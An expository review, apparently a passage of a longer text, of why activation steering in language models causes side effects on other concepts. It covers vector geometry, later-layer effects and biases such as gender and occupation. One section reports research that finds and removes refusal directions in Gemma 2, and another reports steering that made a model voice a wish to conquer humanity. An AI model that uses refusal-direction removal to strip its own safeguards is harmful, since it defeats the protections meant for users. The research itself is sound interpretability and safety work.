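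They then removed the timestamp concept from the network's activations. With the original vector, accuracy improved slightly on photographs that all had timestamps, but dropped considerably on clean ones. With the separated vector, the network did well on both. This is good evidence for the second view, because changing only the vector avoided most of the damage.

But the method assumes that concept directions should be perpendicular and does not test whether they are. In the two-concept calculation, turning δ₁ and δ₂ away from each other by equal amounts until they are perpendicular gives exactly w₁ and w₂. If the model's own directions instead have a cosine of 0.6, the same procedure gives the wrong writing direction for both concepts. Experiments therefore test separately whether perpendicular steering vectors remove side effects in language models.

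### The angle depends on the geometry

Even with clean estimates, how much two concepts overlap depends partly on how one measures angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows this for the last step of a language model. The model turns the preceding text into a vector λ and has a vector γ for each possible next word. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ · γ).

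As with word embeddings, we can multiply all the word vectors by an invertible matrix A and the text vectors by its inverse transpose without changing any prediction. This can stretch and skew the word vectors, which changes the cosines between them, so we cannot determine from the predictions alone which cosines are right.

Park and colleagues propose measuring angles with a causal inner product, which makes every pair of causally separable concepts perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French and male or female.

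To find one, they assume that the language of a word drawn at random from the vocabulary reveals almost nothing about its gender. They draw from the vocabulary and not from ordinary text, where the two might be correlated. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives the resulting formula, in which Σ_γ is the covariance of the word vectors:

⟨x, y⟩_C = xᵀ Σ_γ⁻¹ y

The causal inner product is the ordinary dot product after whitening, which multiplies each vector by Σ_γ^(−1/2) so that the word vectors vary equally in all directions. Suppose four words cover every combination of two concepts, and the model represents the concepts along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their ordinary cosine is 0.6, but their causal inner product is 0.

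The choice of data for the covariance matters. If we whiten the two-concept calculation with the researcher's own correlated examples and there is no noise, the cosine between δ₁ and δ₂ is exactly ρ, whatever the angle between w₁ and w₂. The cosine is then just the correlation between the concepts in those examples, so we can't learn from it how the model arranges the concepts.

Whitening over the vocabulary has a different weakness. The online essay *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that it makes almost everything nearly perpendicular. In Gemma-2B, a small open model, words for joy were spread around zero on the axis for sadness, although opposites would be expected to have a negative overlap. Made-up categories that mixed words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine" gave similar results, and so did the random word vectors of an untrained model. Whitening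 pushes word vectors apart, and random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. A whitened cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that a model keeps two concepts separate. Whitened cosines could still be useful for forecasting side effects.

Ordinary cosines still have some use. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that the freedom to stretch the space depends on where in the model one looks. Attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, compares vectors called queries and keys. One can stretch these without changing the output, so cosines between them may reflect an arbitrary choice of weights. But stretching them does not change the activations that pass from layer to layer, where researchers usually steer. Weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights, also restricts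 the freedom during training, since models that make identical predictions can differ in that sum.

Yao and colleagues also explain why it is risky to compare a difference of means with a probe's weights. Transforming the activations by a matrix A also multiplies the difference of means by A, but it multiplies the probe's weights by the inverse transpose of A. The cosine between the two can therefore change even though the model behaves as before, while their dot product stays the same. So the formula α(w · v), which gives the effect of steering along v on a readout w, has the same result in every geometry.

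### What better measurement cannot fix

All of these corrections need some information about what to separate. Subtracting ρδ₂ requires labels for the second concept, so a researcher has to suspect the confound first. Contrastive Covariance Steering doesn't need these labels, but it does need the other classes to vary along the confound. If a topic appears only in the target's examples, the projection keeps it as part of the target. In the calculation with gender and occupation, women and men have the same scatter in every direction, so with only these two classes and r = 1, A_t is zero and gives the method no information about what to separate.

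No correction is possible when the two concepts are completely correlated. If every woman in the examples is a nurse and every man is an engineer, the labels for the two concepts are identical, δ₁ equals δ₂, and Σ has no inverse within the plane of w₁ and w₂. Even when the correlation is incomplete, recovering w₁ from the two estimates involves dividing by 1 − ρ², which multiplies any sampling error by about 5 at ρ = 0.9. The only real remedy is to find examples that break the pattern, such as male nurses.

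Those examples help only if the model itself distinguishes the concepts. In Elhage and colleagues' small networks, a shortage of space merged some pairs of correlated features into one direction. If a language model did the same with two concepts, even perfectly balanced examples would give the same direction for both. Balanced examples can therefore help decide between the first two views. Overlap that disappears when the examples are balanced came from the measurement, and overlap that remains probably comes from the model.

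Even this test can mislead, because balancing the labels does not necessarily balance what the model infers. If a text mentions a woman but not her job, the model may still represent her as somewhat more likely to be a nurse. The difference of means for gender would then include a component for occupation, even if the two writing directions were perpendicular and the examples contained equal numbers of each job. Stating the job in every example would reduce this problem.

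A concept may also lack a single direction to recover. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a vector estimated in one context fails in another. The first is confounding. For instance, a vector for harmful requests may also encode role-play because many of the harmful examples used it. The second is that the model may represent harmfulness differently in role-play and in direct requests. Removing the confound helps in the first case, but using one vector for both contexts can discard useful information in the second.

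Their method fits a shared direction together with a perpendicular correction for each context. They tested it on grammatical number, harmful requests and toxicity, changing how strongly the context was correlated with the concept after fitting the directions. It still detected the concepts more accurately than ordinary vectors or methods that look for one direction that works in every context. Fitting requires a context label for every example, but the shared direction can then be used without labels.

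Finally, balanced data do not guarantee reliable steering. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) estimated directions for 40 datasets from multiple-choice questions. They randomised whether the desired answer was A or B, and "Yes" or "No" where that applied, so the answer's position and wording should cancel out in the average. But position and wording often still predicted how strongly steering worked on a given question, and in several datasets steering shifted the model away from the desired answer on almost half of the questions. Tan and colleagues used the same steering vector for every question in a dataset, so these differences must come from the activations they added it to and from what the later layers did with the result.

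## Third view: side effects arise in the layers after the edit

On the third view, side effects come mostly from the layers after the edit, because each one computes something new from the changed activation. Comparing directions at the edited layer would therefore miss most of the cause. This could explain the uneven results of Tan and colleagues.

### What the later layers add

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes the activation at the last layer, after steering, as

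h_last = h + αv + R(α)

Here h is the original activation at the steered layer, and R(α) is everything that the later layers add. R depends on α because those layers work from the steered activation. If a concept's score at the last layer is w · h_last, steering changes it by

α(w · v) + w · (R(α) − R(0))

The first term is the overlap between the added direction and the readout. The second is the response of the later layers, which can be large even if w · v is zero. This response has an upper limit because each layer rescales its input to a standard size. The overlap term has no such limit, so if there is any overlap, the first term must eventually exceed the second as more of the direction is added, though the text may be incoherent by that point.

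Even the final step, which turns scores into probabilities, can cause side effects. Suppose the possible next words are "she", "he" and "friend", with word vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). If the vector for the preceding text is (0, 0), each word has a probability of one third. Steering by 2 along (1, 0) leaves the score of "friend" unchanged, but its probability falls to 12 per cent because the probability of "she" rises to 87 per cent. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) proves that a method called dual steering changes the target concept while disturbing unrelated probabilities as little as possible. In this example, keeping "friend" at one third requires also moving perpendicular to the target direction, so dual steering would move the text vector to (2, 1.32).

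### The argument from asymmetry

Suppose a model writes concepts A and B along the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). A later layer multiplies the activation by

W = [[1, −0.5], [0.5, 1]]

and the model then reads A and B along their original axes. The two edits have these effects:

| Edit | After the layer | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Steer A by 1 | (1, 0.5) | B rises by 0.5 |
| Steer B by 1 | (−0.5, 1) | A falls by 0.5 |

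The layer stretches the activation slightly and rotates it by about 27 degrees, which turns A's direction towards B's axis and B's direction away from A's. The cosine between the two directions is 0, which predicts no side effect. No other value would predict both effects correctly, because the cosine is the same in either order and the two effects have opposite signs.

Whitening doesn't help, since a whitened cosine is also symmetric. Different vector lengths could make one effect larger than the other but could not reverse its sign. The argument also rules out the simplest version of the first view, an autoencoder that reads and writes with the same weights, in which each concept changes the other by the same amount.

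Ong and colleagues found such a pair in Gemma-3-4B. Steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of the pairs where both were significant.

Asymmetry alone does not show that later layers transform the edit. In the example, we could leave out the layer and say that the model reads A along (1, −0.5) and B along (0.5, 1), the rows of W, and the effects would be identical. If the layers are linear, the third view is therefore equivalent to the claim that concepts have different writing and readout directions, and that the readouts depend on all the layers in between. But real layers are nonlinear, so the effective readout can change from one text to another.

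Ong and colleagues built a forecast on this idea. Using ordinary, unsteered text, they fitted a matrix W that predicts the activation four or five layers after the edit from the activation at the edited layer. They also fitted a probe rⱼ for each behaviour at the later layer. The forecast effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

rⱼ · (Wvᵢ)

Swapping i and j generally gives a different number, so the forecast can be asymmetric. W comes from ordinary text, so it may partly reflect which things occur together in that text, not only what the layers do to an edit.

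Most directions also seem to have little effect on later layers. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests that added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment. Over ten random vectors, the steering effect changed by an average of 0.06 to 0.16 standard deviations, which is very small. If the original vector also has length 1, the combined vector is at 45 degrees to it, and its cosine with most other concept directions is about 30 per cent smaller. The tests did not measure side effects, but they show that vectors that point in quite different directions can steer a trait about equally well.

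### Perpendicular directions can still interact

Erasure has the same problem. If directions a and b are perpendicular, projecting out b leaves the component along a unchanged at that layer, but not necessarily in later layers. In the example, the layer turns an activation of (1, 1) into (0.5, 1.5). If we remove A before the layer, the output is (−0.5, 1), so B ends up at 1 instead of 1.5. If we remove B instead, A ends up at 1 instead of 0.5.

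*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this effect in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers computed a difference-of-means direction for refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests, and searched for a perpendicular direction that also controlled refusal. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence, which holds if removing either direction leaves the cosine between the activation and the other direction unchanged in every layer considered. Checking this requires running the model, whereas perpendicularity can be checked from the two vectors alone. They added a penalty for such changes to their search and found pairs of directions that barely affected each other.

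The experiment is limited evidence about side effects because both directions controlled the same behaviour, refusal. Later layers may have combined two signals for it, and perpendicular directions for unrelated concepts might not interact as much.

### Features that detect and features that control

A direction can also respond strongly to a concept in the text without much affecting whether the model writes about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) compared these two roles for 100 random sparse autoencoder features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models.

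For each feature, they listed the 20 words that its writing direction would promote if it went straight to the model's output. The feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating words that are on this list. To get its output score, they strengthened the feature while the model read "In my experience," and measured how likely the best-ranked word on the list became.

Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. In the first half of the layers, features usually had high input scores and output scores near zero, while in the last third the reverse was true. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary". Moderate steering with it had no meaningful effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero, but steering with it produced a coherent sentence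 about a girl with messy hair.

The output score does not capture everything a feature does, since an early feature may influence the text through later layers without promoting any word on its list. But the score is useful for choosing features. On AxBench, discarding features with low output scores raised the average steering score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer of the larger model, and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports that choosing the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it. However, features whose directions resembled a probe's tended to steer about equally well in that work, so geometry still matters.

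We can therefore infer little about the side effects of editing one detecting feature from how much it overlaps with another. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found that steering a feature often changes other concepts even when the feature responds to only one.

Only a few features had high scores for both roles. Steering with one for "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly, and steering with one for "mission" produced "statement". Features with high input scores tended to produce words that often accompany the feature's main word. The model seems to have continued the text as if that word were already there. "Lenses" was also on the "contact" feature's own word list, so the direction itself may account for part of the effect.

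### Steering as a change in belief

Bigelow and colleagues propose that steering changes how strongly a model believes that a concept is present. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, some typical of a persona such as a narcissist. They varied the strength of a steering vector for the persona and put up to 128 example answers in the prompt. The probability p of an answer that fits the persona followed

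log( p / (1 − p) ) = b + aα + γNᵏ

where N is the number of examples, α is the steering strength, and a, b, γ and k are fitted constants. The left-hand side is the log odds of the persona. By Bayes' rule, log odds are the sum of a prior, which is the belief before any evidence, and the weight of the evidence. On this reading, the examples are evidence, while steering changes the prior because it adds the same amount whatever the text says. The formula predicted the model's answers at steering strengths left out of the fit, with a correlation of 0.98.

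If steering adds 3 to the log odds, a probability of 1 per cent rises to 17 per cent, while a probability of 50 per cent rises to 95 per cent. The same edit can therefore have very different visible effects in different contexts. The formula holds only over a limited range and fails when steering is too strong.

Bigelow and colleagues did not study side effects. They considered one concept at a time and assumed that its direction was nearly perpendicular to those of other concepts, so in their account steering one concept does not change the model's beliefs about the others. The idea that the model also infers one concept from another is an extrapolation from their work.

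Suppose a model considers a person equally likely to be a nurse or an engineer, and expects 90 per cent of nurses and 20 per cent of engineers to be women. It then gives a 55 per cent chance that the person is a woman. If steering raises the probability of "nurse" to 90 per cent, the probability of "woman" becomes

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83

The edit changed only the model's representation of the person's job, but its inference about gender changed too. When the text leaves gender open, this inference is reasonable, and the model should make the same one from text that explicitly describes the person as a nurse. Removing the inference would make the model ignore real statistical information, though a developer may still want that, for instance in a tool that screens job applicants.

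On this view, however strongly we steer towards "nurse", the probability of "woman" should not exceed 90 per cent, which is the probability the model gives when the person is a nurse. If the text already says that the person is a nurse, steering should hardly change the probability of "woman". With overlapping directions there is no such ceiling, because every further step along "nurse" also raises the score for "woman".

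But inference cannot explain every side effect. For two yes-or-no concepts with fixed statistics, if learning that one is true makes the other more likely, the reverse must also hold, though the sizes of the two changes can differ. If learning that someone is a nurse makes "woman" more likely, for example, learning that someone is a woman must make "nurse" more likely. The side effects between thoroughness and uncertainty therefore need another explanation.

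Little direct evidence supports the extrapolation. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model towards sadness also changed its belief in anger, as measured by a probe. This could be an inference from one emotion to another, but overlapping directions would produce the same result.

Other evidence suggests that steering does not always work by changing a belief. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained models to follow a sequence of moves and write the resulting state after each one. They changed the model's internal record of a state without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80 and 91 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent after random edits of the same kind. The model was therefore computing from the new value, as it should if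 the edit had changed a belief.

Steering vectors for ordinary language tasks behaved differently. Shih and colleagues tested one for putting verbs into the past tense and one for translating English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between activations on prompts with correct examples of the task and activations on prompts with scrambled examples. Vectors shortened to the length of that difference had almost no effect. The researchers also changed which labels stood for which answers. The unedited models adapted, but the steering effect did not switch to the new labels. We would expect it to switch if steering had changed a belief about the answer.

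These tests covered one task and one layer in each of two models, with edits only at the last token, so they don't refute the persona account. But they suggest that strong steering can push a model's activations far outside their normal range, where its behavior may not follow from the statistics of ordinary text or from sensible inference.

### The first view's reply

Even if all of this is true, correlations in the training text could still be the underlying cause, as the first view holds. Training also sets the weights of the later layers, so a model may store the fact that nurses are often women as a connection between two perpendicular directions.

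Hahm and colleagues provide evidence for this view with their fictitious characters, because they also steered the model trained on the documents towards one trait and measured the other. A vector for explaining science like a rubber duck made the model discourage human friendships in up to 70 per cent of answers. A vector for liking owls made it express a liking for acacia trees in up to 60 per cent, and one for an interest in quantum mechanics made it express a wish to conquer humanity in up to 90 per cent. The same kind of steering had no such effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents.

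Hahm and colleagues then removed from each vector its component along the estimated direction of the other trait. The other trait still appeared, in up to 60, 70 and 80 per cent of answers respectively. The side effect therefore requires training on the documents, but not overlap between the estimated directions. These percentages are the highest across many layers and steering strengths, and the effect appeared only within limited ranges of both. The vectors may also still have overlapped with the model's readout of the other trait, which may differ from the direction the researchers removed.

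In a related experiment, indirect links were enough. Hahm and colleagues added documents that paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky as a gift. No document linked whisky to rubber ducks, but after further training on duck-style explanations alone, the model recommended whisky in 64 per cent of answers. A search for documents that mention both whisky and rubber ducks would have missed this connection.

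However, the documents did more than mention the traits together. The instructions for writing them described the link as an established fact. For owls and acacias, the instructions also included explicit rules, for example that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. The model may have learned a rule from which it could infer the second trait. The looser association between nurses and women in ordinary text might have a weaker effect.

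The first view could also explain the asymmetry, because correlations in text can depend on order. The word "lenses" often follows "contact" but seldom comes before it. A model trained to predict the next word learns these ordered patterns, so one concept could make another more likely while the second makes the first less likely. For example, thorough answers may often go on to list uncertainties, while answers that begin by admitting uncertainty may tend to be short. Nobody has shown that this explains the pair Ong and colleagues found.

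Hahm and colleagues did find an asymmetry in experiments that used further training instead of steering. Training the model to express a love of acacias made it express a love of owls in every answer, and training it to express a wish to conquer humanity made it express an interest in quantum mechanics in 97 per cent of answers. But training it to discourage friendships never made it talk like a rubber duck, although training it to talk like a rubber duck had made it discourage friendships. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned not to use the duck's voice because the training answers were in an ordinary style. A count of how often the two traits occur together would be the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted the difference.

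## Do correlations in text show up in the geometry of language models?

If the first view is right, a language model trained on text in which nurses are usually women will have overlapping directions for "nurse" and "woman". Word embeddings behave roughly this way, as do Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders, but both are much simpler than language models. For language models, researchers have mostly compared activations with statistics about society, which are easier to obtain than counts from trillions of words of training text.

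### Gender and occupation

In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues studied four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. To find a gender direction, they took nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he" and collected 3,000 Wikipedia sentences for each word. They copied each sentence, swapping the gendered word for its counterpart, so both words in a pair appeared in the same 6,000 contexts. They averaged each word's activations and took the direction that explained the most variation within the pairs, between 32 and 42 per cent depending on the model.

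Swapping the words removes an obvious confound. If "she" had appeared in more sentences about nursing than "he", the gender direction would have partly encoded nursing. Some confounding may remain, because a model can infer a likely job from "she" alone.

To validate the direction, An and colleagues chose 470 first names, ranging from almost always male to almost always female, and inserted each into the same 240 Wikipedia sentences. They trained classifiers to predict from a name's average activation whether most people with that name are women. One classifier used the whole activation vector, another used only its dot product with the gender direction, and a third used only its dot product with a random direction.

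| Model | Accuracy with whole vector | With gender direction only | With random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 55.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 55.6% |

In three of the four models, a single number did about as well as the whole vector or better. This is a lenient test, because the classifier that uses the whole vector has thousands of inputs and only about 330 names to learn from, so it may overfit. But the result shows that the direction carries information about gender.

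The larger the share of women among people with a name in US Social Security records, the further the name lay towards the female end of the direction, and the more likely the model was to answer "female" when asked for the gender of someone with that name. These correlations were strong in all four models.

An and colleagues then tested whether mentioning a job moves a name along the gender direction. They told the models that a named person had a job, then repeated the name when asking for the person's gender. As a neutral baseline, they used the word "person" in place of a job. The models process text from left to right, so the job can affect the activation at the second mention of the name but not at the first. Across 28 occupations, jobs held mostly by women moved names towards the female end, and jobs held mostly by men towards the male end. The probability of the answer "female" changed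 in the same way.

Jobs had less effect on clearly male or female names than on ambiguous ones, except in OLMo-7B. We would expect this in the models' answers even if a job added the same amount to every name's log odds, because the same change in log odds moves a probability near 0 or 100 per cent less than one near 50.

We would see these shifts if the directions for gender and occupation overlapped, because representing a job would also move the model's representation along the gender direction. But the model could also infer the person's gender from the job and represent it along a direction perpendicular to the one for occupation. An and colleagues did not measure the angle between the gender direction and any occupation direction, so their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

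### Can the gender direction predict biased answers?

The same study also looked at how gender influences the occupations that models predict. An and colleagues took 270 biographies for each of the 28 occupations, half of them about women, and removed the names and gendered pronouns. They then inserted each of the 470 names into every biography and asked the models for the person's job, which took over 12 million prompts.

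In one biography, the person writes daily devotionals for sports fans. Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified the person as a pastor when the name was Luis or Logan, but answered "journalist" when it was Alejandra or Margarete. In general, the more feminine the name, the less often the model identified pastors correctly (a correlation of −0.55) and the more often it identified dietitians correctly (0.68).

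For each occupation, the researchers also correlated the names' positions along the gender direction with the probability of the correct job. If this internal measure detected bias reliably, it would be strong for occupations with biased answers and weak for the others. It matched the bias in the answers only moderately across occupations, with rank correlations of 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 in Mistral-7B. It sometimes failed to reflect bias in the answers, as for nurses and journalists, and sometimes indicated bias that the answers did not show, as for physicians and accountants.

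Only the name changed, so the name must have caused the differences in the answers. But its gender component may not be the cause, because a name also carries information about ethnicity and may be associated with a famous person. Editing the gender component directly is a better test, and when Cyberey and colleagues did this in Qwen-1.8B, most of the largest job gaps narrowed.

The match with Social Security records does not show which correlations in the training text matter. A model could learn that Luis is usually a man from the pronouns near the name, without learning anything about jobs. Text also differs from society, for example in how often it uses the phrase "male nurse". We would expect a model to agree with social statistics if correlations in text shaped it, but this agreement does not show that two concepts' directions overlap because the concepts occur together in text.

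### Competence

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, tested whether information about users' backgrounds changes how expert a model represents them to be. They used the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Their expertise vector was the difference between the mean activations for sentences written as if by an expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and those for sentences written as if by a beginner. None of the sentences mentioned a profession. A prompt's expertise score is how far the activation at its last token lies along this vector.

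Several checks suggest that the vector does capture expertise. Adding it made answers to work-related questions harder to read in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, as measured by sentence length and vocabulary, and subtracting it made them easier. In nearly all of 20 professions, scores were higher when the user's stated profession matched the question. Adults also scored higher than children. The vector influenced hiring decisions too, when the models assessed 111 CVs for an IT job:

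| Model | Hired with vector subtracted | Without steering | With vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

In Llama-3-8B, though, the rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than the accepted ones. Changing a decision with a vector therefore doesn't necessarily show how the model normally makes that decision.

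Fuentes and Mueller then had users state their gender, race or income, with or without their profession. In Gemma-2-2B, White and Black users had higher expertise scores than Hispanic and Asian users. In Gemma-2-9B, scores were high for low-income, Hispanic and Black users. Stating a relevant profession reduced the gaps in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B but often widened them in Gemma-2-9B. However, Fuentes and Mueller report that the differences by race and gender were not significant, so it is unclear how much of this pattern is noise.

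The evidence of bias is clearer for income, because all three models gave low-income users simpler answers than high-income users. But the expertise direction does not seem to explain this difference in Gemma-2-9B, where low-income users had high expertise scores.

Fuentes and Mueller argue that models can have biased representations even when their behaviour looks unbiased. Their best evidence is that reading levels mostly did not vary with race or gender, while some expertise scores did. The hiring task provides no such evidence, because names that signalled race and gender made no significant difference to hiring rates or expertise scores. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, hiring rates for the four groups were between 47 and 50 per cent, and average expertise scores were between 34.9 and 35.1. With only 111 CVs per group, the test could have missed a difference of several percentage points in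 hiring rates.

The groups ranked in mostly the same order in the base models, before instruction tuning. This suggests that the differences come from pretraining, but Fuentes and Mueller did not count how often text associates any group with expertise.

They compared the directions of several work-related traits, including expertise, adaptability and collaboration. Most of the cosines were high, although the vector for experience was less similar to the others. The traits may well go together in text, but the second view offers another explanation. If the positive examples for every trait were also generally flattering, all the vectors would contain a component for praise. *ConceptBasis* (2026) describes a similar distortion from correlated examples in models that combine images and text.

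### Politeness, friendliness and other styles

Asking a model to write in one style also affects other styles in its answer. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, collected 12 styles that researchers often request from chatbots, such as polite, friendly, concise and expert. They asked GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B to respond in each style, and had Qwen3-8B judge whether the styled answer or a neutral one showed more of each of the 12 styles. If the styled answers have a win rate of 50 per cent for a style, the request had no effect on that style.

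When asked to be concise, the models gave answers that seemed more expert than their neutral answers only 25.6 per cent of the time, and more helpful 23.2 per cent of the time. The effects were not always mutual, since asking for expertise made answers seem more efficient (66.0 per cent) but asking for efficiency made them seem less expert. Cho and colleagues also report that social styles such as friendliness tend to make answers less efficient.

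Length explains part of this. Longer answers generally seemed friendlier and more empathetic, and an expert answer may need room for detail. When Llama-3-8B was asked to be both concise and expert, its win rate for expertise rose from 28 to 71 per cent, but its win rate for conciseness fell from 81 to 48. The two requests themselves seem to conflict, regardless of how the model arranges its concepts.

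Politeness and efficiency behaved differently in Qwen3-8B:

| Request | Win rate for politeness | Win rate for efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 70% | 44% |
| Efficient | 22% | 52% |
| Polite and efficient | 98% | 64% |

If the effects of the two separate requests added on a log-odds scale, asking for both would give win rates of about 39 per cent for politeness and 46 per cent for efficiency. The actual rates were much higher, so the side effects of the separate requests do not reflect a fixed trade-off between the styles.

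In a larger experiment with eight models and 13 styles, Cho and colleagues kept the styled and neutral answers to similar lengths. Side effects were still common, and the win rate for an unrequested style differed from 50 per cent by 16.6 points on average. The similarity between style names in a text-embedding model explained only 8 to 17 per cent of the variation in win rates. Embeddings partly reflect how people use words, so this is weak evidence that simple associations between the names are not the main cause of the side effects.

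These results concern behaviour under prompting. A request to be concise can change which facts a model includes, how it explains them and how a judge perceives the answer. Cho and colleagues did not measure the angles between the styles' directions, so we can't infer from the coupling between conciseness and expertise whether those directions overlap. The judges were also language models. Two of them had nearly identical average win rates but agreed on only 76 per cent of individual comparisons, and people might judge the answers differently even where the models agree.

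### Counting co-occurrences in the training text

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often both terms of a fact, such as France and its capital, Paris, appeared together in models' training data. OLMo's developers publish its training data, so the researchers could search about 2 trillion tokens for training sequences that contained both terms. For GPT-J, an older open model, they used counts from whole documents.

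For each type of fact, they fitted a linear approximation to the model's computation:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the activation for the subject, such as "Miles Davis", and o is the final activation, from which the model predicts the answer, such as "trumpet". They tested each map by using it to edit s so that the model would give a different answer, such as "guitar". The success rate correlated strongly with how often the subjects and answers occurred together (0.82), and less with how often the subjects (0.66) or the answers (0.59) occurred overall.

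Edits worked more than 90 per cent of the time once the terms had occurred together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, common types of fact had good linear maps even early in training, so the correlation is less likely to reflect only longer training.

The result links co-occurrence to the model's internal structure, but it concerns whether a linear map exists, not the angle between two concept directions. Merullo and colleagues left associations such as the one between pilots and men to future work, because "pilot" does not lead to "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris". It is also hard to infer frequencies in the training data from the quality of the maps. Their estimates of how often a single term occurred were within a factor of ten about 70 per cent of the time, but their estimates for pairs of terms were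 barely better than guessing the average.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) compares co-occurrence with geometry more directly, using the vectors with which Gemma scores possible next words. The inner products of these vectors closely match those predicted by a model based only on co-occurrence. In both Gemma and the co-occurrence model, what a narrower category adds to a broader one, for example what "bird" adds to "animal", is nearly perpendicular to the vector for the broader category. Earlier work had found this pattern in language models. Co-occurrence alone is enough to produce it, so it does not require a special mechanism for hierarchies.

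Karkada and colleagues made a similar comparison for historical years. Two years appear together less often the further apart they are, and the researchers used their theory to predict from this that the years' vectors lie along a rippled curve. They found the curve both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in a language model's activations.

These predictions are specific, so the agreement is better evidence for the first view than a match with social statistics is. It doesn't prove that the models learned the geometry from co-occurrence, since another process could produce the same shape. Gemma's word vectors also belong to the last step of the model, while researchers usually steer in earlier layers. Years and animal categories are unusually regular, so an association such as the one between politeness and competence may leave a much weaker pattern.

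Simple counts can also fail to explain what a model does. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examines stories that OLMo 3 wrote about people in given occupations. When the prompt did not state a gender, the model chose women more often than US labour statistics would suggest, except in jobs held overwhelmingly by men. Each stage of training after pretraining further raised the odds that the model would choose a woman. Yet the supervised fine-tuning examples contained only 7.7 per cent more female than male tokens, too small a surplus to explain the change. Correlations between gender and particular occupations could still have contributed, because a total count doesn't show which occupations the gendered words appeared with.

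### When directions form during training

Directions can also change late in training. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) estimated directions for six emotions at successive checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They gave each checkpoint a little extra training on dialogues so that it could follow instructions.

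Steering towards anger had little effect until about 68 per cent of the way through pretraining, then quickly became effective. The model could already express anger when prompted to. Steering towards fear also worked relatively early, while steering towards sadness, surprise and disgust worked later and more weakly. Around the time steering towards an emotion began to work, that emotion's direction changed abruptly from one checkpoint to the next.

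The overlap between concept directions may therefore differ from one checkpoint to another. She and her colleagues compared each emotion's direction only with its own earlier versions, so their cosines do not show whether anger and sadness moved closer together. They also did not count how often the training text mentions each emotion. Those counts might have explained why anger became steerable before sadness.

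### Changing the training data

The most direct way to test whether a correlation causes overlap is to change the correlation and retrain. Karkada and colleagues deleted the co-occurrences between months, but only for word embeddings. Hahm and colleagues trained language models on documents that linked unrelated traits, but most of the side effects remained when they removed the estimated overlap. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that training data cause side effects than that they do so through overlapping directions.

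A more decisive experiment would train several models on texts that are identical except for the share of nurses who are women, say 50, 75 and 90 per cent. Researchers would then estimate the gender and occupation directions in each model from the same balanced examples, which state both gender and occupation. If the first view is right, the cosine between the two directions should rise with the share of women. If correlations affect only the later layers, the cosine should stay the same, but steering gender should change the predicted job more as the share rises.

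Invented concepts would make a cleaner test than nurses and women, because many other words in the text also link those two. Researchers could create many pairs of concepts and choose at random which pairs to correlate. If the angle between the two concepts' directions was consistently different in the correlated pairs, the difference would have to come from the correlation.

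## Does the angle between two directions predict the side effects of steering?

In the autoencoders that Prieto and colleagues trained, the overlap between two directions exactly predicts the effects of steering. Ong and colleagues tested this in language models by steering about 50 behaviours one at a time, measuring the effect on all the others, and comparing the results with the angles between the steering vectors.

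### Measuring side effects

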